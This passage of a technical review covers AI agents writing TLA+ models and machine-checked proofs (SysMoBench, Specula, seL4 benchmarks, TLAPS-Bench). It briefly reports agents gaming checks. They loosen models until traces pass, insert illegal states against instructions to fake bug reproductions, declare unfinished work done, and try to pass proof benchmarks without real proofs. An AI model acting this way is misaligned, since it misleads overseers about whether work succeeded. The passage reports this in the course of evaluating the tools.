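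This kind of error makes a system model much less useful. The ZooKeeper bugs that Ouyang and colleagues found were in places where programmers had split a single protocol step into several. A model that repeats the protocol leaves out those smaller steps, but it looks convincing because the protocol is correct.

### How much the tasks give away

SysMoBench may also overestimate what AI can do, because people have already done much of the work before the agent starts. The task description for etcd lists the message types to model, the four roles a server can have and the permitted changes between them. It also specifies how servers respond to a higher term number, when they may vote and how a leader confirms that a log entry is safe. It excludes membership changes, snapshots, asynchronous storage and several optimisations. Whoever writes such a description would need to know etcd, Raft and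 TLA+ well, and would have done a good part of the work of writing a specification.

The benchmark also selects the source code that the agents read. Its largest system has 5,360 lines, while MongoDB's replication code has tens of thousands. An engineer with a whole repository must first find the relevant files, and a language model reading much more code may lose track of the relevant parts. Cheng and colleagues found that debugging utilities and detailed comments distracted the agents from the main logic even in the shorter extracts.

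Of the six tasks in formal specification, the benchmark mainly tests whether AI can understand code and write a model at a level of detail someone else has chosen. Experts state the properties and set up the comparison with the code. Adding etcd to the benchmark took one person four days, mostly on the logging. The benchmark doesn't yet cover updating a model after the code changes, although the team is looking for a way to measure how maintainable the models are.

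The SIGOPS article partly answers this criticism. It reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read a repository and decide for themselves what to model, but it gives no separate scores for them. The task descriptions are also useful to human engineers, because listing the actions and exclusions is a sensible way to begin a specification.

### What a full score would establish

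Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the code is correct, because the code may do things that the model doesn't allow and that no trace recorded. Replacing model checking with a machine-checked proof wouldn't help, because the proof would still be about the model rather than the code.

Suppose ZooKeeper's logging recorded a follower's epoch update and its later write to disk as one event, and no test run crashed between the two. A TLA+ model that treats them as one step would match every trace and could satisfy every property, but it would leave out the data-loss bug that Ouyang and colleagues found there.

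For finding bugs, a model that is slightly too permissive is usually better than one that is slightly too strict. If the model allows something the code never does, TLC may report a false alarm, but it will still examine everything the code does.

Scoring a model on whether it satisfies the properties also assumes that the code has no bugs. If the code violates a property, a faithful model must violate it too, and would lose marks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a violation in a fully conforming model would point to a bug in the system. In 2025, few models were accurate enough for this to matter.

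### Starting from plain English

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results than SysMoBench, mainly because the two projects tested different language models in different ways. The researchers asked language models to write specifications from descriptions in English. At best, 26.6% of the results parsed and 8.6% passed TLC. In SysMoBench's rerun, most language models scored near 100% on syntax.

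| | SysMoBench (2025) | Bisharat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Source code and a list of actions to model | Comments taken from an existing TLA+ specification |
| Language models | Four of the strongest then available | 25 with downloadable weights, many of them small |
| Attempts | Best of five | One |
| Corrections after errors | Up to three rounds | None |
| Main figures | Best result for each system | Average over all 25 language models |

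The group tested 25 language models on 26 specifications with four kinds of prompt, so each kind produced 650 results. One kind gave three worked examples, and a second added instructions about each part of a specification. The other two supplied part of the original specification and asked for the rest. The prompt with worked examples produced the most results that parsed, 173 of 650. The prompt with added instructions produced the most that passed TLC, 56 of 650.

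These are the best averages over the 25 open-weight models, though a summary on the project's website calls them the best results across 30 models. Individual models did far better. Qwen3 30B, for example, parsed 23 of 26 specifications from the worked examples. In a side experiment with five commercial language models and the same prompt, GPT-5 parsed all 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 parsed 24. So the low average for syntax mostly reflects weak language models that had one attempt and no error messages to learn from. Some of the errors would also be easy to repair automatically. As in SysMoBench, the language models often used mathematical symbols in place of plain-text operators, and some added semicolons, which TLA+ doesn't use.

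GPT-5's results also suggest that long source code makes even valid syntax harder to write. GPT-5 wrote valid TLA+ for every English description in one attempt, but with the basic agent it failed to do so for etcd in five attempts with corrections. The etcd model had to be much more detailed than many of the specifications in the English study, so the length of the input may not be the only cause.

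The TLC figures are harder to interpret. Three of the four prompts produced no passes among the open-weight models, and Bisharat and colleagues conclude that success requires the step-by-step instructions. But they attribute more than 97% of the failures with those three prompts to the set-up, including missing modules and conflicts between directories, and GPT-5 passed on seven of the 26 specifications without step-by-step instructions. With the instructions, most of the TLC failures came from invalid configuration files. A pass also doesn't establish that a specification matches its description, so it is closer to SysMoBench's running stage than to its conformance check.

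The descriptions varied in quality because the group took them from whatever comments the original authors had written. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in FormalLM, an earlier benchmark by the same researchers. FormalLM also took its descriptions from comments and its specifications from a single public collection, and it had no exact way to grade answers. TLA+-Bench uses specifications from 13 repositories and grades answers with a model checker.

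### A property inferred from four traces

SysMoBench supplies the properties, and the English study starts from descriptions that people wrote. A single report from 2026, *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, describes an AI that had neither. Baris Erdem gave a tool called attest a small program that used etcd, along with logs of four runs. The tool used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a TLA+ model and a property, then ran TLC.

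The program used a lease, a temporary claim that a client must keep renewing. Etcd's client library stores renewal confirmations until the program reads them. If the program cancels the lease and then reads an old confirmation, it may treat the lease as still active. Someone had reported this problem in April 2026, after the language model's training data ended, and etcd's developers had not yet fixed it.

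Etcd gives each change to its data a revision number. In the logs, the cancellation had number 3, and the confirmation that the program read afterwards had number 2. The AI proposed a rule that once the lease has ended and the program has read a confirmation, the confirmation's number must not be lower than the current one. TLC explored 55 states and found a violation in six steps. The run cost about 30 cents.

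Erdem worried that attest's instructions to look for bugs had led Claude to the answer. To check, Erdem repeated the experiment without attest, replaced the revealing names in the logs with labels such as `op_a_returned`, and asked neutrally which rules such a system should obey. Claude again proposed a suitable rule and noticed the violation, and the run cost 19 cents. In another test, attest checked six properties of a program that Erdem had written to be correct, exploring 485,401 states and reporting no violation.

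The 30 cents don't include finding the bug. Erdem already knew about the problem and wrote the program to trigger it, so the logs contained the evidence. Since attest requires its model to allow every recorded run, TLC was bound to find the bad sequence once the AI had proposed the right property. The second experiment shows that the AI could notice the problem without any TLA+. TLC added a counterexample that a person can rerun and check without trusting the AI.

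As printed, the property doesn't mention the order of events. A program that read the confirmation before cancelling the lease would have done nothing wrong, but could end in a state that violates the property, unless the rest of the model excludes that order. Erdem describes the result as one case and says that repeating it on several new bugs in different projects would be more convincing.

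## Specula: AI agents that write models of system code and check them

Specula searches a whole repository for bugs without being told where to look, whereas Erdem gave attest a small program that he or she knew contained one. Specula's coding agents work out what the system should guarantee, write TLA+ models of the code, compare the models with the running system and search them for bugs. Cheng and colleagues have tried it on 48 open-source systems, at a median price of $57. At that price, it may make more sense for engineers to order a new model whenever the code changes than to maintain the old one.

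### Deciding what to model

In SysMoBench, experts supplied the properties and listed the actions to model, but Specula's agents have to do both themselves. They start with the invariants, which they gather from the code, comments, tests, documentation, bug reports and change history, and they must cite evidence for each one.

Raft requires a committed log entry to be in durable storage on a majority of servers. MongoDB's replication follows Raft, but engineers can configure it to count an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory, which makes writes faster. An agent found the code change that introduced this option, and therefore replaced the Raft rule with a weaker one. Under the new rule, no server may report an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log. In TLA+, this is `commitIndex[s] <= Len(log[s])` for every server `s`.

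The agents then write a reference model that includes every behaviour an invariant depends on and leaves out the rest. For Papaya, a hash table that many threads can use at once, one invariant was that no entry gets lost. The model therefore includes the marker byte and pointer in each slot, but omits the function that chooses the slot.

Searching the whole reference model could take too long, so the agents derive smaller models from it, each covering one scenario. They again have to cite evidence that the scenario matters. In the database ScyllaDB, programmers had repeatedly fixed the code that handles a server losing its vote during a membership change, and the fixes in different places were inconsistent. An agent made this a scenario, and checking the resulting model revealed a new bug that could leave a read waiting.

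Another scenario, for etcd, concerns a server that still acts as leader after it has been replaced and answers a read with old data. The agent ruled out crashes and allowed only two reads. It replaced the voting procedure with a single step that picks a server whose log is sufficiently up to date, and merged two other steps whose intermediate state didn't matter. Ouyang and colleagues had simplified ZooKeeper's election by hand in much the same way. In principle, any violation in a scenario model is also a violation in the reference model, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out violations in the behaviour the scenario model omits.

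### Why matching the logs is not enough

The agents compare their models with the code by trace validation. They based each action in a model on a particular place in the code, so they can find where to add logging, a job that took MongoDB's engineers four weeks. The agents had to repair their models for all 48 systems.

The easiest repair is to make the model more permissive, since a model that permitted everything would match every log. An agent that is only trying to make the logs pass can therefore remove conditions until they do. Cheng and colleagues call this overfitting and say it was less of a problem when human experts made the repairs.

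One example comes from Kudu, a data store that uses Raft. A Raft leader sends its followers messages such as "after entry 1, add entry 2". Suppose a follower already has entries 1, 2 and 3, all committed, when a delayed copy of that message arrives.

| | What the follower does | Its log afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | Finds that it already has the same entry 2, and changes nothing | 1, 2, 3 |
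| Overfitted model | Deletes everything after entry 1, then adds entry 2 | 1, 2 |

When messages arrive in order, there is usually nothing after entry 1 to delete, so the two models behave alike. The agent wrote the overfitted version to make the model accept a recorded run, and it did. TLC then checked the model against a Raft invariant called State Machine Safety, which requires any two servers to agree on every entry that both regard as committed. TLC also explores runs in which messages arrive late, so it found the case in which the follower loses a committed entry. The correct repair deletes entries only if they conflict with those in the message.

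Trace validation thus rules out models that allow too little behavior, and checking the invariants rules out many that allow too much. But an invariant can fail because the model, the invariant or the code is wrong, and the agent has to decide which. Specula relies on later steps to expose a wrong decision.

| The agent's mistake | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| It blames the code, but the model is wrong | The real system will not reproduce the bug |
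| It blames the model, but the code has a bug | Trace validation rejects the "corrected" model |
| It adopts an invariant that is too strong | The search keeps finding violations in legitimate behaviour |
| It adopts an invariant that is too weak | Nothing |

The safeguard in the second row works only if a recorded run includes the behaviour that the agent has excluded. Bugs of this kind survive because ordinary runs seldom trigger them, so an agent could sometimes remove a real bug from the model and the model would still be consistent with every log. An invariant that is too weak, as in the last row, produces no violation to investigate.

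The last step is to reproduce each violation in the real system. The agent writes a test that forces the code through the sequence of events TLC found. It starts with calls that any client could make, then adds pauses between them, then sets up conditions such as a value left behind by a crash, and finally adds pauses inside the code. It is not allowed to insert an illegal state directly or change the program's logic. Of the violations that got this far, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the model or the invariants. Without this step, engineers would have had to sort out about one false alarm for every real bug.

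### A deadlock in GCC's parallel library

Programs built with GCC, a widely used compiler, can use the libgomp library to spread work over several threads. Libgomp's developers asked the Specula team to check a patch that adds a faster barrier, a point where each thread waits until the others arrive. The new barrier was probably the "flat" barrier that Malcomson (2025) proposed in *libgomp*, a message to GCC's developers. Specula found one bug in the patch and another in an existing barrier.

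The bug in the existing barrier involves threads that sleep while they wait. When new work arrives, the library is supposed to wake a thread and set a flag to show that tasks are pending. The code has two paths that wake a thread, and one of them doesn't set the flag. The agent's invariant required the flag to be set whenever the library wakes a thread for a task.

TLC found an order of events that breaks this rule. It involves a detached task, which counts as complete only when some thread announces that it is. After all the threads at the barrier have gone to sleep, a thread from outside the group makes the announcement. This wakes a thread but leaves the flag unset. The woken thread finds no sign of work and goes back to sleep, so the remaining tasks never run and no thread gets past the barrier.

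To reproduce the bug, the agent added a pause to the outside thread so that its announcement always came after the other threads had gone to sleep. The program then deadlocked every time, and a libgomp developer confirmed the bug. The whole run took about six hours of computing, and people spent an hour and a half reviewing the two bugs.

The deadlock dated from 2021. In May of that year, Yeung (2021) fixed a similar hang in *openmp* by adding one line that sets the flag when completing a task makes new tasks available. The two bugs are probably related, and if so, a programmer had already recognised the rule but applied it in one case and not in another. Ordinary tests did not reveal the omission because it causes a deadlock only if the threads fall asleep at the wrong moment.

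Specula finds deadlocks mostly through TLC's built-in check, which reports any state from which no further step is possible. Only 0.9% of Specula's invariants are liveness properties. The built-in check does not detect threads that keep retrying without making progress, because they can always take another step. Tang and colleagues had found such a bug in one of Asterinas' locks with a hand-written model. Specula can look for bugs like this too, but does so only for the few models small enough to search completely.

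### Results on 48 systems

Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but not yet fixed. Model checking revealed 200 of them, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading or modelling the code. One bug in HashiCorp's Raft library lets a leader with a stalled disk keep sending the messages that tell its followers it is alive, so they never elect a replacement and the group can't commit anything. Another bug, in MongoDB, could mark the wrong data-migration task as ready, so that the database deletes the wrong data.

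The team has reported 89 bugs to developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Four projects account for 46 of the 68 confirmed bugs, and 30 of the 48 systems have no confirmed bugs so far. MongoDB is one of the 30, with 15 bugs, reported or unreported, that its developers have neither confirmed nor rejected. Cheng and colleagues say that Specula has no false positives because it reproduces every bug in the real code. Reproducing a bug proves that the code behaves as described, but the developers may still consider that behaviour correct. The same problem arises with the Claude Agent SDK.

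The total of 249 also includes bugs found by several versions of the tool. The latest version found 136 bugs in 14 systems, and earlier versions found the other 113 in the remaining 34. The team expects that the latest version would find more bugs in those 34 systems but lacked the resources to rerun everything.

A comparison on five systems better shows what Specula adds to an ordinary coding agent. The systems were MongoDB, the blockchain programs Autobahn and CometBFT, the Raft library sofa-jraft, and libspdm, which devices use to authenticate each other. Every agent received the same prompts.

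| Agent | Language model | Bugs found | SysMoBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specula | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 100% |
| Claude Code with the official TLA+ tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 82% |
| Claude Code alone | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 81% |
| Specula | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 93% |
| Specula | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 47% |

The ordinary agent left important behaviour out of its models, checked fewer properties than Specula and did not compare its models with the running code. Giving it the official TLA+ tools made little difference, so its problem was not a lack of knowledge of the language. All seven of its false alarms came from libspdm, five without the tools and two with them. In one, the agent had assumed that the protocol verifies a certificate at a point where the protocol does not guarantee this.

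The SysMoBench scores are weaker evidence than the bug counts. Eight of Specula's nine authors also created the benchmark and wrote the properties for these five systems, whereas confirmations from outside developers don't depend on the benchmark. The scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. With Sonnet, Specula scored 93%, seven points below its score with Opus, but found less than a sixth as many bugs.

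Weaker language models also followed the rules less reliably. With Sonnet, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction step. The agent eventually recognised 33 of them as false, but for the other six it broke its instructions by inserting illegal states into the running system to make the reproduction succeed. Haiku often declared the job finished when it wasn't. In the installation notes, Cheng and colleagues tell users to choose a strong language model and set it to reason at length, because Specula finds noticeably fewer bugs otherwise.

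### Cost compared with modelling by hand

Cheng and colleagues report that a check costs between $19 and $168 per system and takes between 1.4 and 9.9 hours, with medians of $57 and 3.7 hours. For systems with several modules, these figures appear to be averages per module. The five systems in the comparison have 19 modules, which cost $50.73 each on average. That makes a total of about $964, or an average of $193 per system, which is more than the reported maximum of $168. The group's figure of about $16 per bug also fits a total of $964 for 62 bugs.

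Claude Code alone cost much less, between $2.19 and $6.27 per module depending on the system. Running it on the 19 modules must therefore have cost between $42 and $119, or $21 to $60 for each of the two bugs it found. Specula cost far more in total but less per bug. The team did not test whether Claude Code would have found as many bugs if it had run repeatedly on the same budget.

The cost depended more on the complexity of the code than on its length. One module of CometBFT took 670 agent steps to check and repair, more than four times as many as any other module, and TLC visited 393 million distinct states while checking it.

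Several of Specula's authors had previously modelled ZooKeeper and Asterinas by hand. *Leveraging TLA+ Specifications to Improve the Reliability of the ZooKeeper Coordination Service* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) started from the published description of ZooKeeper's protocol. That description uses the letter Q for different sets of a leader's supporting followers at different steps, so the specification needed three variables. It also omits what happens when too few followers reply, which the group had to work out. The model checker TLC then found two mistakes in the first version of the specification.

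Next, the group wrote a more detailed specification from the source code. ZooKeeper's developers advised them to "implement the minimum required" and to include an action only if it revealed something important about the protocol. Over several rounds, the group replayed paths from the specification in the real system and corrected the differences. For instance, the specification assumed that a client already has a session when it sends a write, but in ZooKeeper, opening a session is itself a transaction that a majority of servers must confirm.

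Ouyang and colleagues did not publish how many hours they spent on these specifications. The hours in their later paper cover only subsequent refinements, so the best available figure for the total time is the "months" given in Specula.

A closer comparison is with Asterinas, where Tang and colleagues spent 65 person-days writing specifications for twelve modules and matching them to the code, or about five and a half person-days per module. Specula averaged 2.8 hours and $51 per module on its five systems. Neither Asterinas nor ZooKeeper is among the 48 systems, and the modules may differ in difficulty. But the gap is so wide that drafting a model and connecting it to the code have almost certainly become much cheaper.

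People still have to review the results. In the libgomp case, review took 45 minutes per bug. If that were typical, reviewing the 62 bugs from the five systems would take 46.5 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $4,650, nearly five times as much as the agents did, and fixing the bugs would be extra. The libgomp reviewers had a developer who knew the code well, so people new to a system might need longer.

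### Writing a new model instead of maintaining the old one

Suppose a team ran Specula on its system every week and kept none of the models.

| Basis | One run | 52 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the Specula paper | $57 and 3.7 hours | About $3,000 and 190 hours |
| Average for the five systems, all modules | $193 and 10.6 hours | About $10,000 and 550 hours |

Either sum would pay for at most a few weeks of an engineer's time. Generating a new model from the current code for each weekly check would also avoid most of the usual causes of drift, because nobody would have to remember to update the old one. On the Internet Computer, a programmer reintroduced a fixed bug after the engineer had put the model aside, and a weekly check might have caught it.

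The sum leaves out the work of reviewing bug reports. Many reports would repeat bugs the team already knew about. Someone would have to match them to the earlier reports, even though each run would produce a new model, perhaps with different names and invariants. The tests that reproduce each bug would help, because they run against the code and don't depend on any model. The team could keep them in its ordinary test suite after deleting the model.

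A run that finds no bugs would be hard to interpret, because the code might be sound or that run's model might have left out the part with the bug. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the agents are not guaranteed to model everything relevant or find every property the system should have. They report no results from repeated runs on unchanged code, so it is unclear how much the findings vary by chance.

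Some of the maintenance would move to Specula, which has about 24,800 lines of code and 5,500 lines of instructions for the agents. It has changed quickly. An early version won the TLA+ Foundation's 2025 competition (Kuppe 2025, *Presentation of the TLAi+ Challenge Winning Project*), but by May 2026 the team had archived it and replaced it with the current agents. But all of Specula's users share this work, whereas each team has to maintain its own specifications.

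The more serious objection is that a new specification may repeat the code's mistakes. About 87% of Specula's invariants cite the code or its comments as evidence, and only 20% cite documentation or published literature (an invariant can cite several sources). If a programmer changes a rule by accident, an agent that later writes a new specification may read the changed code and conclude that the new rule is intended. MongoDB's programmers weakened the durability rule on purpose, and the agent was right to follow them. If they had weakened it by mistake, the agent would have had to recognise the mistake from the same kind of evidence.

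Invariants taken from code can still expose bugs where one part of the code contradicts another. In libgomp, one wake-up path set the flag and the other didn't. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, one module notified every dependent component when it set up a backup group but none of them when it removed the group. In both cases, the agent could infer the rule from the code that obeyed it. It would have had much less evidence for the rule if the code had been wrong everywhere in the same way.

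During a run on another SONiC module, an agent proposed the invariant that the two gateways serving a link are never both on standby. TLC kept finding situations in which both were, such as the middle of a handover, and the agent revised the invariant four times before it held. Cheng and colleagues consider the final version correct. But an agent that keeps adding exceptions until the violations stop could also excuse a real bug, and a person who had approved the original invariant might want to see each exception.

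A team could therefore keep the invariants and replace only the model. The invariants are much shorter and change only when the system's purpose or design does. Specula's collection of case studies already includes a folder where users can put a paper or a plain-English list of invariants to guide the agents. A person would still have to write or approve the list, but the agents would take over the model, the logging and the comparison with the code, which go out of date fastest.

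No published results show how well either approach works over time. Cheng and colleagues checked 48 systems but do not report following any of them through successive versions. The nearest outside evidence is from pKVM, a program that isolates virtual machines on Android. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) reports that an agent based on OpenAI's Codex, building on an existing framework, wrote and refined specifications for a recent version of pKVM and found four substantial new bugs. This shows that an agent can extend what people have already written, but not how much work it takes to keep specifications up to date as the code changes.

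Such evidence does exist for hand-written models. The Asterinas group checked five successive fixes for a bug in a lock called RangeLock, in which a waiting thread never wakes up. Model checking found a fault in each of the first four, and the fifth passed. The ZooKeeper group checked competing fixes against the same invariants and found that fixing one bug could make another harder to fix. It eventually changed the protocol so that a follower must record the leader's history before it records the new epoch, and ZooKeeper's developers merged the resulting fix.

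The ZooKeeper group edited its existing model for each proposed fix. An engineer who already has and understands such a model may well finish sooner by editing it than by waiting hours for a new one.

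## AI-written proofs for existing specifications: seL4 theorems and TLA+ protocols

Specula may find no bug in a model with three servers even if there is one with five. A machine-checked proof can cover any number of servers, but it takes far more work. The two refinement proofs of seL4 took 11 person-years. Language models suit this work in one respect, because a proof checker rejects every invalid step. Several groups have measured how much of the proof work AI can do once people have described the system and stated the property. Some tested AI on single theorems from the finished seL4 proof, and one asked agents for complete proofs about TLA+ models.

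### Single theorems from seL4

An Isabelle proof in the seL4 style is a list of commands. Isabelle tracks the remaining goals, and each command simplifies a goal, splits it into smaller ones, or proves it using earlier lemmas. The proof is finished when no goals are left.

Selene, an early benchmark, contains 340 theorems from seL4. GPT-4 had the best average success rate on it, 27.06%, which *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites as the best earlier result. The paper's system, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). It uses a language model with seven billion parameters, which a company can run on its own hardware without sending confidential code to anyone else.

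To train AutoReal, the group replayed existing seL4 proofs and recorded the goals before and after each command. A language model then wrote about 200,000 explanations of what the individual commands had achieved. The group trained AutoReal on whole proofs with these explanations between the commands, so that it could learn to predict how a command changes the goals without running Isabelle. The training data contained no proofs of the 660 test theorems.

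Along with each theorem, AutoReal receives the definitions and lemmas used in its human-written proof. A test on 105 of the theorems measured how much this helps.

| Version | Theorems proved, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Original language model | 1 |
| With the definitions and lemmas | 6 |
| With the training | 24 |
| With both | 57 |

The list of lemmas is a substantial hint, because the seL4 proofs contain tens of thousands of them and choosing the right few is part of writing a proof. Zhang and colleagues supplied the list to test proof writing separately from the search for lemmas, and they expect engineers to supply it in practice. But an engineer who has no proof yet can only guess which lemmas it will need.

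The gain over Selene is also smaller than the difference between the two percentages. AutoReal had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and with five attempts its success rate was 37.12%. The two projects also used different theorems. Most of the 341 proofs that AutoReal found were short, with an average of about two commands each (670 in total).

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for a system that uses Isabelle to guide the search. A small language model proposes 128 possible next commands for a set of goals, and Isabelle runs them. Other tools repair commands that fail and discard goals for which they find a counterexample. The system then continues from the most promising goals. If it gets stuck, it calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to conventional automatic provers.

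This system proved 77.6% of the theorems in its test sets, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. Again, it did better on theorems with short proofs. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human-written proofs, and it proved around 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system saves 71.1% of the effort of writing proofs. They based this on how many opening lines of each human-written proof the system needed before it could finish the rest, not on timing anyone. An engineer working on a new proof would not have those lines, and one line may take a minute or a week to find. It is also unclear how they calculated the figure, because if the system proves 77.6% of the theorems with no help, its average saving across all the theorems should be at least 77.6%.

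The way a system searches can matter more than the language model it uses. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for earlier proofs in which the goals changed in a similar way and shows them to the language model as examples. On 200 seL4 theorems, the system proved 125 with GPT-3.5 and 102 with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers' reconstruction of Selene's method, with five attempts per theorem, proved 56 with GPT-3.5 and 77 with GPT-4.1.

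There is little evidence about stronger language models. He and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on one theorem, which states that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers in the kernel's data. The human proof has three commands. Both language models misused a command that seL4's engineers rely on for reasoning about programs, and both cited lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of error messages did not help. Both language models date from 2025, and no seL4 results seem to have appeared for the coding agents of late 2026, which can search a repository and run a proof checker for hours.

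### What the finished proof supplies

The proof about swapping capabilities is short because it relies on an earlier lemma for the hard part. The lemma shows that storing one capability creates no dangling pointers, and the proof applies it to each half of the swap. Before that, someone had to decide that the absence of dangling pointers should be an invariant, and phrase it so that every kernel operation preserves it.

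Every theorem in these tests comes from a finished human proof, so it is true, useful and correctly phrased. But seL4's engineers often had to correct the specification while writing the proof. Invariants took up most of their work on the first refinement proof. The published figures don't separate finding the invariants from proving them, so nobody can convert a success rate on single theorems into person-years saved.

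### Inductive invariants and leader election in etcd

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on proofs for which they have to find the invariants themselves. An agent receives a TLA+ model and a property, and must write a complete proof that the TLA+ Proof System accepts. If the property is false, the agent can give a counterexample instead.

One task concerns leader election in etcd's version of Raft. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and a server becomes leader of a term when a majority of the servers vote for it. The property, LeaderUniqueness, is that no term has two leaders. As with mutual exclusion for the spinlock, it is true but too weak to prove directly. Suppose three servers are in the following state.

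| Server | Role in term 5 | Votes it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Leader | A and B |
| B | Candidate | B and C |
| C | Follower | None |

There is only one leader, so the property holds. But B has a majority, and it can become a second leader in the next step. The real protocol never reaches this state, because B would have had to vote for both A and itself in the same term. A proof that uses only LeaderUniqueness can't rule the state out.

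The agent therefore needed an inductive invariant, meaning a property that holds after any step if it held before that step. To prove a property P, such an invariant, Inv, must meet three conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Init ⇒ Inv | Inv holds in every initial state |
| Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′ | If Inv holds before a step, it holds after the step |
| Inv ⇒ P | Whenever Inv holds, so does P |

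The agent's invariant, simplified, was that every leader has votes from a majority and no server votes for two candidates in one term. The state in the table violates the second part. The invariant implies LeaderUniqueness because any two majorities of the same group share at least one server. If one term had two leaders, the shared server would have voted for both, which the invariant forbids.

The second condition usually takes most of the work, because the agent must show that every action in the model preserves every part of the invariant. To avoid wasted effort, agents can have TLC start from any state that satisfies a proposed invariant and search for a step that breaks it. A counterexample such as the state above shows what the invariant is missing. If TLC finds nothing, the agent still has to write the proof.

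### What the agents proved, and what it cost

The full collection has 265 properties from 95 specifications. Cheng and colleagues retired most of the specifications after AI had proved their properties, and tested agents on the 70 properties of the remaining 12. The 12 include Ouyang and colleagues' models of ZooKeeper, Microsoft's model of CCF, and Specula-generated models of etcd and HashiCorp's Raft library. A property counted as proved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs.

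The group tested four OpenAI language models, all running in Codex, at different settings for how long they reason. The costs below cover all three runs on all 70 properties, including the failures.

| Language model and setting | Proved, out of 70 | Total cost | Cost per proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 31 | $329 | $10.61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 25 | $98 | $3.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 30 | $1,086 | $36.21 |
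| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 15 | $5,602 | $373.48 |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum | 7 | $31 | $4.44 |

The accepted proofs from Sol's maximum setting average 504 lines, so $11 is very little compared with the cost of human proof work, although Cheng and colleagues do not say how long experts would have needed for the same proofs. Extra effort brought diminishing returns. Raising Sol from the low to the maximum setting added six properties for another $231, or about $39 each.

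Sol's 31 successes are also unevenly spread. Fifteen come from FLASH, a protocol that keeps several processors' copies of the same memory consistent, and Sol proved all fifteen even at the low setting. On the other 11 specifications, it proved 16 of 55 properties, or 29%. For etcd, it proved LeaderUniqueness and a rule about matching logs. It failed to prove either that servers agree on committed entries or that committed entries survive, and these properties matter more to someone storing data.

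ZooKeeper was harder still, and Sol proved none of its 18 properties. In the protocol model, a server catches up by copying the leader's whole log. In the more detailed system model, the leader can send only the missing entries, tell the server to delete conflicting ones, or send a snapshot. A proof must show that each of these operations preserves the invariant, so the detail that helped Ouyang and colleagues find bugs also makes the proof longer.

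Choosing a better invariant can avoid much of this work. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines on two ZooKeeper leadership properties, with separate invariants for messages, transactions and synchronisation, and ran out of its allowance. Astra proved both properties by treating a recorded vote and an acknowledgement in transit as the same thing, a claim of support for a leader. It then only had to show that each action preserves these claims, and could use the same argument for many of the actions.

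Incomplete proofs accounted for 1,455 of the 2,068 failed attempts by all the language models. In these, the agent didn't find a strong enough invariant, or proved some lemmas but never connected them to the property being proved. In another 537 attempts, it gave the entire proof to the automatic solvers without breaking it into smaller steps.

Astra's attempt at a database protocol failed in this way despite starting from a good idea. The protocol should guarantee that concurrent transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time. Astra gave every transaction a rank and showed that, under certain conditions, each transaction ranks higher than those it depends on, so the dependencies can't form a cycle. It still had to show that every action preserves those conditions. Committing one transaction can abort others and change several records, but Astra kept sending the whole question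 to a solver as a single step, and the solver never finished it.

Some agents tried to pass without proving the property. The benchmark therefore prevents them from changing the model or the property, and requires a proof of every lemma they rely on. It also rechecks each submission with clean copies of the tools. Any team using agents for proofs would need similar independent checks, because an agent's own report of success isn't enough.

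### First proofs of write-ahead logs

The group also used its tools to prove specifications that had no machine-checked proofs. Three of them, OSWALD, SlateDB and Walgit, describe write-ahead logs, in which a database records each change before applying it so that it can recover after a crash. Their authors had checked them extensively with model checkers, and the agents proved all 14 of their properties. The group's other new proofs cover a queue in TLC that stores states on disk, and Bosco, a protocol that tolerates malicious servers and previously had only a proof on paper.

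These results hold for configurations of any size, but they apply only to the models. For etcd, one AI wrote the model and another proved a property of it, so the result applies to the running code only if Specula's comparison of the model with the logs was good enough.

Preparing the proofs also exposed mistakes in the specifications. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems while building the benchmark and had fixed 35 before publishing. In one case, an agent noticed that MongoDB's specification let a single transaction read through two routers (the servers that pass requests to the right machines) at different timestamps. Model checking had missed this because its configuration had only one router.

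### Repairing proofs after a change

Before language models, researchers tried to automate the upkeep of proofs. *Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) presents tools for Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. When a change breaks a proof, these tools compare the old and new versions of the system and use the difference to transform the old proof, whereas ordinary proof automation searches for a new one from scratch.

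*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) describes one of these tools, which handles a change from one data type to an equivalent one, meaning that a program can convert every value to the new type and back without loss. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends the tool to types in which different values can count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. The theorem is still true after such a change, and the tool only has to restate the old proof for the new type. Restating proofs would not have been enough for seL4's reply capabilities, which made some of the old invariants false.

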